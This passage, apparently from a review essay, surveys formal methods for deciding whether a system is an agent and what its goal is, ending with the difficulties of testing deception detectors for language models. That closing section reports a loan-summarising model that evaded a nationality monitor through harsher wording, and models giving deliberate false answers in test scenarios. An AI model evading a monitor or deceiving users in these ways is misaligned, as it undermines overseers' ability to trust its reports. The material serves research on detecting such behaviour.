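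But the comparison still doesn't penalise agents for the computation they use in planning, so any slow device can also be described as an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the device does. To correct this, Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the weight of a goal whose description is ℓ bits long, for example from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ.

Whether the correction works depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Orseau and colleagues cite two, one by Filan and colleagues and an earlier one by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of length ℓ and running time t a weight of about 2^(−2ℓ)/t, so it already counts the length twice.

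Suppose a device turns left or right according to the result of a long calculation unrelated to the maze. Its program has 100 bits, and its running time of about a trillion steps adds 40 bits. Rewriting the program as a goal adds another 10 bits, and after 1,000 moves the unknown error rate adds 10 more.

| Weight of a device | Weight of a goal | Cost as a device (bits) | Cost as a goal (bits) | Better explanation |
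|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−ℓ/t | 2^−ℓ | 140 | 120 | Agent, by 20 bits |
| 2^−ℓ/t | 2^−2ℓ | 140 | 230 | Device, by 90 bits |
| 2^−2ℓ/t | 2^−ℓ | 240 | 120 | Agent, by 120 bits |
| 2^−2ℓ/t | 2^−2ℓ | 240 | 230 | Agent, by 10 bits |

Under Schmidhuber's prior, the correction only makes the two penalties for length equal. It still does not penalise the agent's computation, so a pointless but slow device can still look like an agent. Under the prior of Filan and colleagues, the correction gives the right answer here, but the reason has little to do with planning, because the added penalty depends on the length of the goal's description. A 1,000-bit goal is penalised by another 1,000 bits even if its best actions are obvious, while a 20-bit goal that requires an enormous search is penalised by only another 20.

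The correction is therefore ad hoc. A more principled method would count the steps spent planning towards a goal in the same way as the steps a device takes. This would also fit Dennett's idea of efficient prediction, which accounts for the effort each prediction requires. But the interpreter and the agents would then incur about the same penalty for planning, and the ceiling would return to roughly c bits.

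### Telling a goal from a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann consider whether simplicity can separate what a person wants from their mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which can be any function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill and biases. The observer already knows the complete policy, so watching longer can't help.

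Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless. If a robot always goes right towards the balloon in cell 9, all of these descriptions fit:

- It wants the balloon and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the balloon and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
- It wants nothing, and its planner makes it go right whatever the reward.
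- It wants to go right in each cell, and takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last three descriptions. Applying the planner to the reward always gives the policy, so no pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can build each of the last two descriptions from the policy, so they are almost as simple as any explanation can be. The second is about as simple as the first, because it only changes the signs of the reward and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for programming languages in which such operations are short.

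They also argue, without proof, that the description most people would accept is more complex than these. It has to specify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large each one is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy specifies what people paid, but not how much of the price was a mistake. Judgements about that differ between cultures, and the same person may change their mind. If this argument is right, a simplicity prior favours the wrong explanations.

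The 2018 comparison avoids most of this problem by fixing the planner, so that an agent makes only random mistakes. An agent with no preferences must then choose at random, so the observer can't attribute a regular habit to it. If the planner could vary, every device would also be in the agent class, as a planner that ignores its reward, and the two classes would overlap completely.

The reversed goal can't be fully ruled out, just as it couldn't be on the staircase with a balloon at each end. If the observer of the corridor robot treats all error rates as equally likely, four moves to the right have a likelihood of 1/5 for either balloon, so the observer can't tell which one is the goal. But the likelihood under the agent mixture is still 1/5, so the posterior probability of agency is 0.76, which shows that it can be easier to determine whether a system has a goal than what the goal is.

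The drawback is that systematic mistakes count against agency. Suppose the triangle takes the best action on 30 of its 40 moves. On the other ten it faces a wall and always goes right, although left would be best. If each move has only one best action, describing the moves with the formula for random errors takes 35 nats once the goal is known. An explanation that allowed a separate habit at walls would take only 9, so the fixed planner adds 26 nats to the description of a competent agent with one bad habit.

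Armstrong and Mindermann think that assuming people make random errors is too strong, because human biases are systematic, and that assuming only that simpler explanations are more likely is too weak. They look for assumptions between these two about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They call these normative assumptions, and observation alone can't supply them. "Agents and Devices" (2018) makes one by fixing the planner, and an observer who replaces that planner needs another normative assumption.

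### Checking a machine's beliefs

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* uses a consistency test instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the true state of the world and has to infer it from its inputs. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer knows how the system works inside. The observer proposes a POMDP and a map from each internal state to a set of beliefs about the hidden state of the world. The system counts as an agent under this interpretation if its internal state changes so that the corresponding beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and if its output is always the best action given those beliefs.

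The worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. Under the interpretation, the number represents the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. If the number is 0 and the machine receives input 1, the number changes to 0.25, as Bayes' rule requires in the proposed decision problem. The machine's outputs match a known optimal solution to that problem.

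The beliefs only have to be consistent, so they can be wrong about the machine's actual surroundings, and the machine never receives the rewards that the observer attributes to it. This makes trivial interpretations possible again. For any machine whose internal state changes deterministically, the observer can satisfy both conditions by saying that the hidden state of the world is an exact copy of the machine's state and that the machine earns a reward for the output it gives in that state.

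The test excludes some random machines, such as one that tosses a coin internally at each step and outputs the result. The inputs are the same whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Bayes' rule requires the same beliefs either way. The optimal policy assigns only one action to each set of beliefs, but the machine can output either result, so it fails the test. A machine that follows Bayes' rule only approximately also fails, so the test would exclude most animals and people. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one way to define an agent and don't claim that every agent must satisfy it.

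### Optimal for some goal

McGregor and colleagues return to outward behaviour and examine all the goals and beliefs that an observer could consistently attribute to a system. An attribution consists of an imagined environment that sometimes produces a success signal, which the system doesn't necessarily receive. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success.

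Every system has a permissible goal attribution, though it may be trivial. In an environment where success never happens, all policies do equally well, just as they do when the reward is always zero. A stricter requirement is that a policy be the only optimal one for some environment. The policies that meet this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some environment. The proof uses an environment that gives a system a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as it does exactly what the policy prescribes. After a single deviation, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually, while one that deviates on its first action has only the initial 3/4 chance. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal,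 because its chance of success is an average of the chances of other policies, at least one of which must do as well.

Systems that are optimal for some goal behave in no special way, except that they aren't random. McGregor and colleagues describe this as a challenge to the 2018 approach. In their second paper, they doubt that behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, and they note that the 2018 method assumes that both classes are well defined.

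The result rules out defining an agent as a system that behaves optimally for some goal, since a falling stone would qualify. It is less of a problem for a comparison of likelihoods, because the environment in the proof contains a complete copy of the policy. Describing that environment takes about as long as describing the corresponding device, and the goal-based explanation predicts no better, so a Bayesian observer gains nothing by adopting it. The theorem also shows how much the comparison depends on the prior over goals, because without one all permissible attributions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot be used to determine which attributions are better. They suspect the answer may involve bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited resources.

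Limited memory already changes one of their results. In a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a motorway has infinitely many identical exits and the driver needs to take the second, but has no memory and can't count exits. A driver who always continues never leaves, and one who always turns off takes the first exit. A driver who continues with probability p succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Among drivers without memory, the only optimal policy is therefore to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds with probability 1/4.

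Whether the driver's coin-tossing counts for or against agency depends on what the observer thinks the driver can remember. An observer who considered only agents with perfect memory would see the coin-tossing as a series of errors, or as the behaviour of a random device. An observer who knew about the missing memory could recognise it as the best possible attempt to reach the second exit.

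## Comparing whole policies and changing the environment

A recorded path shows what a system did in the situations it met, but not what it would do in others. When the robot in the corridor of nine cells moved right from cell 5 to the balloon in cell 9, it never entered cells 2, 3 and 4. Eight of the 128 devices fit its four moves, but only one of them also moves right from cells 2, 3 and 4. A robot that follows this rule reaches the balloon from anywhere in the corridor, while one that turns left in cell 4 doesn't reach it from there. After the same four moves, both robots have the same posterior probability of agency.

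An observer who can change the environment can create new situations and watch how the system responds. If an observer knows the system's complete policy, they can compare it with the policies that various goals would produce.

### Moving the balloon

In the example of ten moves up a corridor, one balloon lay ahead of the triangle and the posterior probability of agency was 0.87. Suppose the observer now moves the balloon behind the triangle, still in the corridor, and the triangle can see this.

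All ten moves so far were best actions for an agent that wants this balloon. By Laplace's law, its next move is a best action with probability (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12. The best action is now "down", and the other three moves share the remaining 1/12 equally, so "up" has a probability of 1/36. The other three goals have only about 1/20,000 of the agents' weight, so the observer can ignore them.

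The devices react only to the last action and the cell in front, both of which are unchanged. The triangle has already moved up ten times in this context, so the device mixture gives "up" a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 4) = 11/14 and "down" a probability of 1/14.

The odds before the move were 6.5 to 1 in favour of agency. Multiplying them by the ratio of the two predictions gives the new odds.

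| Next move | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Odds for agency | Posterior probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down, towards the moved balloon | 11/12 | 1/14 | 83 to 1 | 0.99 |
| Up, away from the moved balloon | 1/36 | 11/14 | 0.23 to 1 | 0.19 |
| Up, with the balloon left where it was | 11/12 | 11/14 | 7.6 to 1 | 0.88 |

If the observer had left the balloon alone, the triangle would have needed another 33 moves up to provide as much evidence for agency as this one turn. Both explanations predict "up" in the unchanged corridor, so each further move there adds only a little evidence for agency.

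The new situation also helps the observer who gave the "keep going" device a tenth of the device prior. Under that device, another move up is certain. The observer's posterior, which was 0.18, rises to 0.99 if the triangle turns back and falls to 0.006 if it keeps going.

The test depends on which goal the observer assumes. A triangle that wants to reach the place where the balloon used to be will keep going, and so will one that wants the balloon but didn't notice it move. Suppose the observer gives such hypotheses half of the agents' prior weight. The agent mixture then gives "up" and "down" the same probability, 17/36. If the triangle keeps going, the posterior probability that it is an agent falls only from 0.87 to 0.80, so this is stronger evidence about which goal the triangle has than about whether it has one. If it turns back, the posterior rises to 0.98.

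This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's question of whether a mouse wants one particular piece of cheese or any piece. An observer can replace the cheese and see how the mouse behaves. This experiment can distinguish many goals that look identical on one path, though not goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses changes of this kind to define agency. Under its definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. The idea comes from Dennett's description of agents as moved by reasons. A firm sets the price it expects to be most profitable, so it would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow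 of water as well as any plug could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. They imagine changing which side the cheese is usually on, and an observer could also change how slippery the floor is.

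| World | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice carries the mouse to the wrong side with probability 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

A mouse that switches to the left in the second and third worlds, and only there, is evidently choosing its direction to get the cheese. In the last row, the change is too small to alter the best choice, so if the mouse keeps going right, the experimenter can't tell whether it is an agent or acting from habit.

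The mouse has to know about the change, and Kenton and colleagues make this condition precise by separating two kinds of variable. Some describe a single trial, such as which way the mouse goes and where it ends up. Others, which they call mechanisms, describe the rules behind all the trials: how slippery the ice is, where the cheese usually lies, and the mouse's own decision rule. The experimenter changes a mechanism for all later trials, lets the mouse learn, and records the decision rule it settles on. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would not be a fair test because the mouse would have no chance to adapt. Their algorithms use enough of these experiments to infer, under certain assumptions, which mechanisms respond to which others, and then identify the decisions and the objectives those decisions serve.

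To test whether the triangle adapts its rule, the observer would have to change what its actions do, for example by swapping the controls so that "up" moves the triangle down. A triangle following the fixed rule "go towards the balloon you can see" would then move away from the balloon for as long as the experiment lasted, whereas one that learns would eventually correct itself. Moving the balloon is a weaker test, because the fixed rule takes the balloon's position as an input, so a triangle following it would still pass.

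### The thermostat and the rock

The two accounts give different verdicts on several simple systems.

| System | Comparison of explanations | Adaptation to changed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline, because both descriptions are about equally simple | Not an agent |
| Thermostat together with the people who design it | Depends on the outputs the observer records | An agent |
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Depends on the devices the observer considers | Not an agent |
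| Game-playing network after training | An agent, if its goal is much simpler to state than its weights | Generally not an agent |

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would keep switching the heater on whenever the room was cold. Designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The learned policy is frozen after training and won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment. By the same reasoning, the rock would be part of an agent if a plumber had picked it from a pile to fit the pipe. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system, as in the Bayesian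 comparison.

Much of the disagreement about the thermostat disappears if both accounts use the same observations. Suppose the observer alters the heater so that it cools the room, and the thermostat still switches it on at each of the next three readings below the set point. Under the goal "keep the temperature near the set point", switching it on is now a mistake. If both explanations allow for an error rate of 0.1, each of these actions has a probability of 0.1 under the goal and 0.9 under the mechanical rule. After three readings, even odds become 729 to 1 in favour of the device. The observer has to assume that an agent would know about the change, because a person who didn't know would also switch the heater on at first and would act differently only after noticing the room getting colder.

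Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the 2018 method. One is that it considers only what a system does, so it may mistake an accident like the rock for an agent. Whether it does so depends on what the observer records. If the output is the rock's position over time, the device "stay put" predicts it perfectly, and assuming a desire to block the pipe doesn't improve the prediction. But suppose that the output is the rock's size, that rocks come in 100 equally common sizes, and that only one size fits. A device explanation that treats all sizes as equally likely gives the fit a probability of 0.01, while an explanation in which an agent wants to stop the water and chooses correctly nine times in ten gives it 0.9. With equal priors, the rock then has an absurdly high posterior probability of agency, 0.99.

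The observer could avoid this conclusion by giving rocks a low prior probability of agency, or could test it by widening the pipe. An agent would change to the new size with probability 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 split among 99 wrong sizes, including the old one. Under the device explanation, the rock keeps its size. If it does, the posterior probability that the rock is an agent falls from 0.99 to 0.08.

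Their other objection concerns systems with very few possible behaviours, which a goal can't describe more briefly than a rule does. Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and then goes left or right. Only four fixed rules can map what it sees to what it does. If these have equal weight, always going to the cheese has a likelihood of 1/4 under the device mixture. If the possible goals are getting the cheese and avoiding it, and agents never err, the likelihood under the agent mixture is 1/2. The posterior probability of agency is 0.67 and stays there however many trials the observer watches, so the objection holds here. Changing the effects of the mouse's actions could help, though.

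The adaptation test has weaknesses too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it doesn't define which variables count as mechanisms. They describe one mouse with two diagrams that represent essentially the same causes, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the diagram that labels some variables as mechanisms. Repeated trials make the label clearer, because a mechanism is then whatever stays fixed from one trial to the next. The test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, and it requires an experimenter who can change the world and wait for the system to learn.

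The trained game-playing network shows why an observer might want both accounts. The goal of winning predicts its moves well as long as the rules stay the same. If the rules were changed so that the player who would have lost now wins, a frozen network would presumably keep playing to win under the old rules, and the goal of winning would predict its moves badly.

### How probable a whole policy is

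Suppose the observer of the corridor robot can look up its move in all seven cells. A policy drawn at random is "always move right" with probability 1/128. If the observer instead draws one of the two balloons at random and works out the best policy for reaching it, that policy is "always move right" with probability 1/2. The ratio is 64, so with equal priors the posterior probability of agency is 0.98. For the same error-free agents, the path of four moves alone would give a ratio of 8 and a posterior of 0.89. Adding the moves for the three unvisited cells raises the ratio from 8 to 64 if the robot goes right in all of them. Otherwise the ratio falls to zero, because no other policy that fits the path is best for either balloon.

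Xu and Rivera extend this comparison from two balloons to all possible rewards. They consider three ways to draw a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random in every state.
- Uniform reward sampling gives every transition between states a random reward from −1 to 1, then finds an optimal policy for those rewards.
- Uniform sparsity sampling gives random rewards to only some of the transitions and almost none to the rest, then finds an optimal policy.

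The goal-directedness of a policy is its probability under one of the reward-based methods divided by its probability under a less goal-directed method. A policy scores highly if it is optimal for many of the rewards the observer might draw. The sparse version adds a preference for simple goals, because rewards in a few places are simpler to specify than rewards everywhere. It should also favour far-sighted policies, which must cross many unrewarded states to reach a reward.

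Xu and Rivera can estimate the ratio of the two probabilities with a classifier because of the way they generate its examples. Toss a fair coin, draw the policy by reward sampling if it lands heads, and draw it at random if it lands tails. Let R be the probability of the policy under reward sampling and U its probability under random sampling. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed heads, given the policy, is

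p = ½R / (½R + ½U) = R / (R + U)

The probability of tails is 1 − p = U / (R + U). Dividing the first by the second cancels the common denominator:

p / (1 − p) = R / U

If a well-calibrated classifier gives a policy a 0.8 probability of coming from reward sampling, the policy is four times as probable under reward sampling as under random choice. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, so U is about one in a million and R is about four in a million. Training the classifier requires only examples of both kinds of policy, which are easy to generate.

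### What the classifiers learned

In the main test, with 10,000 random decision problems of this size, the best clue to a policy's origin was how often it kept the system in the same state. Every state in these problems had an action that did this, and that structure mattered. When Xu and Rivera removed it, made the effects of actions random, and solved for 10,000 random rewards, even the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times.

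That is roughly what random choice would produce. If these problems also had ten states and four actions, 10,000 policies drawn at random would include about 48 matching pairs and hardly any larger groups. Every policy is then about equally likely to be optimal for a random reward, so the ratio is always close to 1 and the policy gives no evidence of a goal. A policy can reveal a goal only if some policies in that environment are useful for many goals and others for few. Telling sparse rewards from dense ones was harder still, and the classifiers for the small decision problems failed at it.

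A larger test used a simulated taxi that collects and delivers passengers. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on rewards in one per cent of the states and 50 on rewards in all of them, and a neural network learned to tell the two groups apart. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in other taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings stayed about the same, even when Xu and Rivera swapped all the actions in pairs, so that the taxi stayed put in the same states as before but acted differently everywhere else. A measure of how well a policy serves a goal should have dropped sharply. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were detecting something else, such as how often the taxi stayed put.

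Xu and Rivera tested the classifier on the language model LLaMA-2-7B, comparing training on one random token in each text with training on every token. Accuracy exceeded 70 per cent for models trained on every token. The classifier also labelled a model trained on people's preferences between whole texts as sparsely trained, with about 66 per cent accuracy. They call this result tentative.

However, sparse training is not the same as having a goal. In a maze, moving from rewards everywhere to a reward in one cell changes what the system is trying to reach. In the language model test, both kinds of feedback reward the model for predicting the next token. Feedback on a randomly chosen token pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as feedback on all the tokens, but with more noise. If the feedback defines a goal, both copies had the same goal, and the classifier learned to recognise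 how much feedback they had received.

Xu and Rivera raise part of this objection themselves. They don't want a classifier that assumes a certain kind of training makes a system goal-directed, because that is the hypothesis they hope to test. They also warn that the classifier may have learned quirks of the training process. More speculatively, they suggest that ordinary pre-training, which gives feedback on every token, might produce capable models without goals. The experiment can't support this suggestion if both copies had the same goal.

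In an appendix, Xu and Rivera compare their method with the 2018 one. They draw rewards uniformly and score a complete policy, whereas Orseau and colleagues weight the possible goals, allow agents to err, and score one path given the system's inputs. Orseau and colleagues also use a mixture of devices where Xu and Rivera use random policies. Xu and Rivera regard their random policies as a rough approximation of that mixture and call the 2018 version more elegant.

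### Two other baselines

In 2023 Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a measure that compares the lengths of two descriptions. As Xu and Rivera present it, the first is the shortest program for any policy that serves a given goal at least as well as the observed policy does, and the second is the shortest description of that goal. The score is the first length minus the second, using the goal that makes this difference largest. If the observed policy serves a 50-bit goal so well that no program shorter than 5,000 bits can match it, the score is at least 4,950 bits.

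Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, a measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues, compares behaviour with a family of policies for each goal. For each achievable level of success, the family contains the most random policy that reaches that level. The measure then compares the best-fitting policy's prediction with random guessing.

### Why language models are harder

The observer of the gridworld knows the map and assumes that the triangle knows it too, so only the goal is uncertain. With a language model, the observer has to infer both what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. If a model gives a false answer, it may believe the answer and be trying to tell the truth, or it may know the answer is false and be trying to mislead. Both explanations predict the same answer, so repeating the question won't show which is correct.

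Choosing the outputs is also difficult. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions if the observer allows any goal about those actions. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so finding that it aims to produce that text would be uninformative. A useful goal has to concern something the text brings about, such as a change in what a reader believes.

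In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examine these problems for strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples because the labels depend on claims about the model's beliefs and goals.

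Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without having any idea what its owner believes. An experimenter could check whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about a language model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, which is the agent explanation, or only acquired a habit of harsh wording, which is the device explanation.

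They recommend changing the prompt and watching how the behaviour changes, much as the observer moved the balloon. But a prompt can change what the model believes as well as the situation it is in. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed its belief about its own identity, in which case the claim was false but not a lie. When Gemini instead played characters from a set of invented scenarios, it almost always gave its real identity after a message telling it to stop role-playing.

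One of those scenarios casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An observer who takes the false assurance as evidence of a goal to deceive assumes that the model believed the scene was real.

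Instructions can also produce wrong answers that look like deception. In another test, the prompt said that a correct answer would help the user cause serious harm and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. A model trying to mislead the user would be unlikely to admit this. Smith and colleagues think it may have been trying to refuse while still following the format instruction.

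A model's written reasoning sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive, which shows that the model intended to deceive. The lack of such a statement is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. If researchers label only stated intentions as deception, they also can't tell whether a detector recognises deception or just the words that describe it.

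Another approach separates what a model can do from what it tries to do. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures a model's abilities in controlled settings, then calculates how well it could perform a task if it used them fully. Performance below that level suggests that the model isn't applying its abilities to the task. Failing at a task beyond the model's abilities therefore doesn't count as evidence that it lacks the goal. But because the experimenter chooses the task, the method only measures commitment to a known goal and doesn't search for unknown ones.

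Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place models in realistic simulations with other agents and observe how their behaviour changes under different constraints, without first defining their goals. They concede that such simulations may stop being relevant as people find new uses for the models. As the invented scenarios suggest, a model may also recognise a simulation as a test, in which case the observer learns how it behaves in a world it takes to be artificial.
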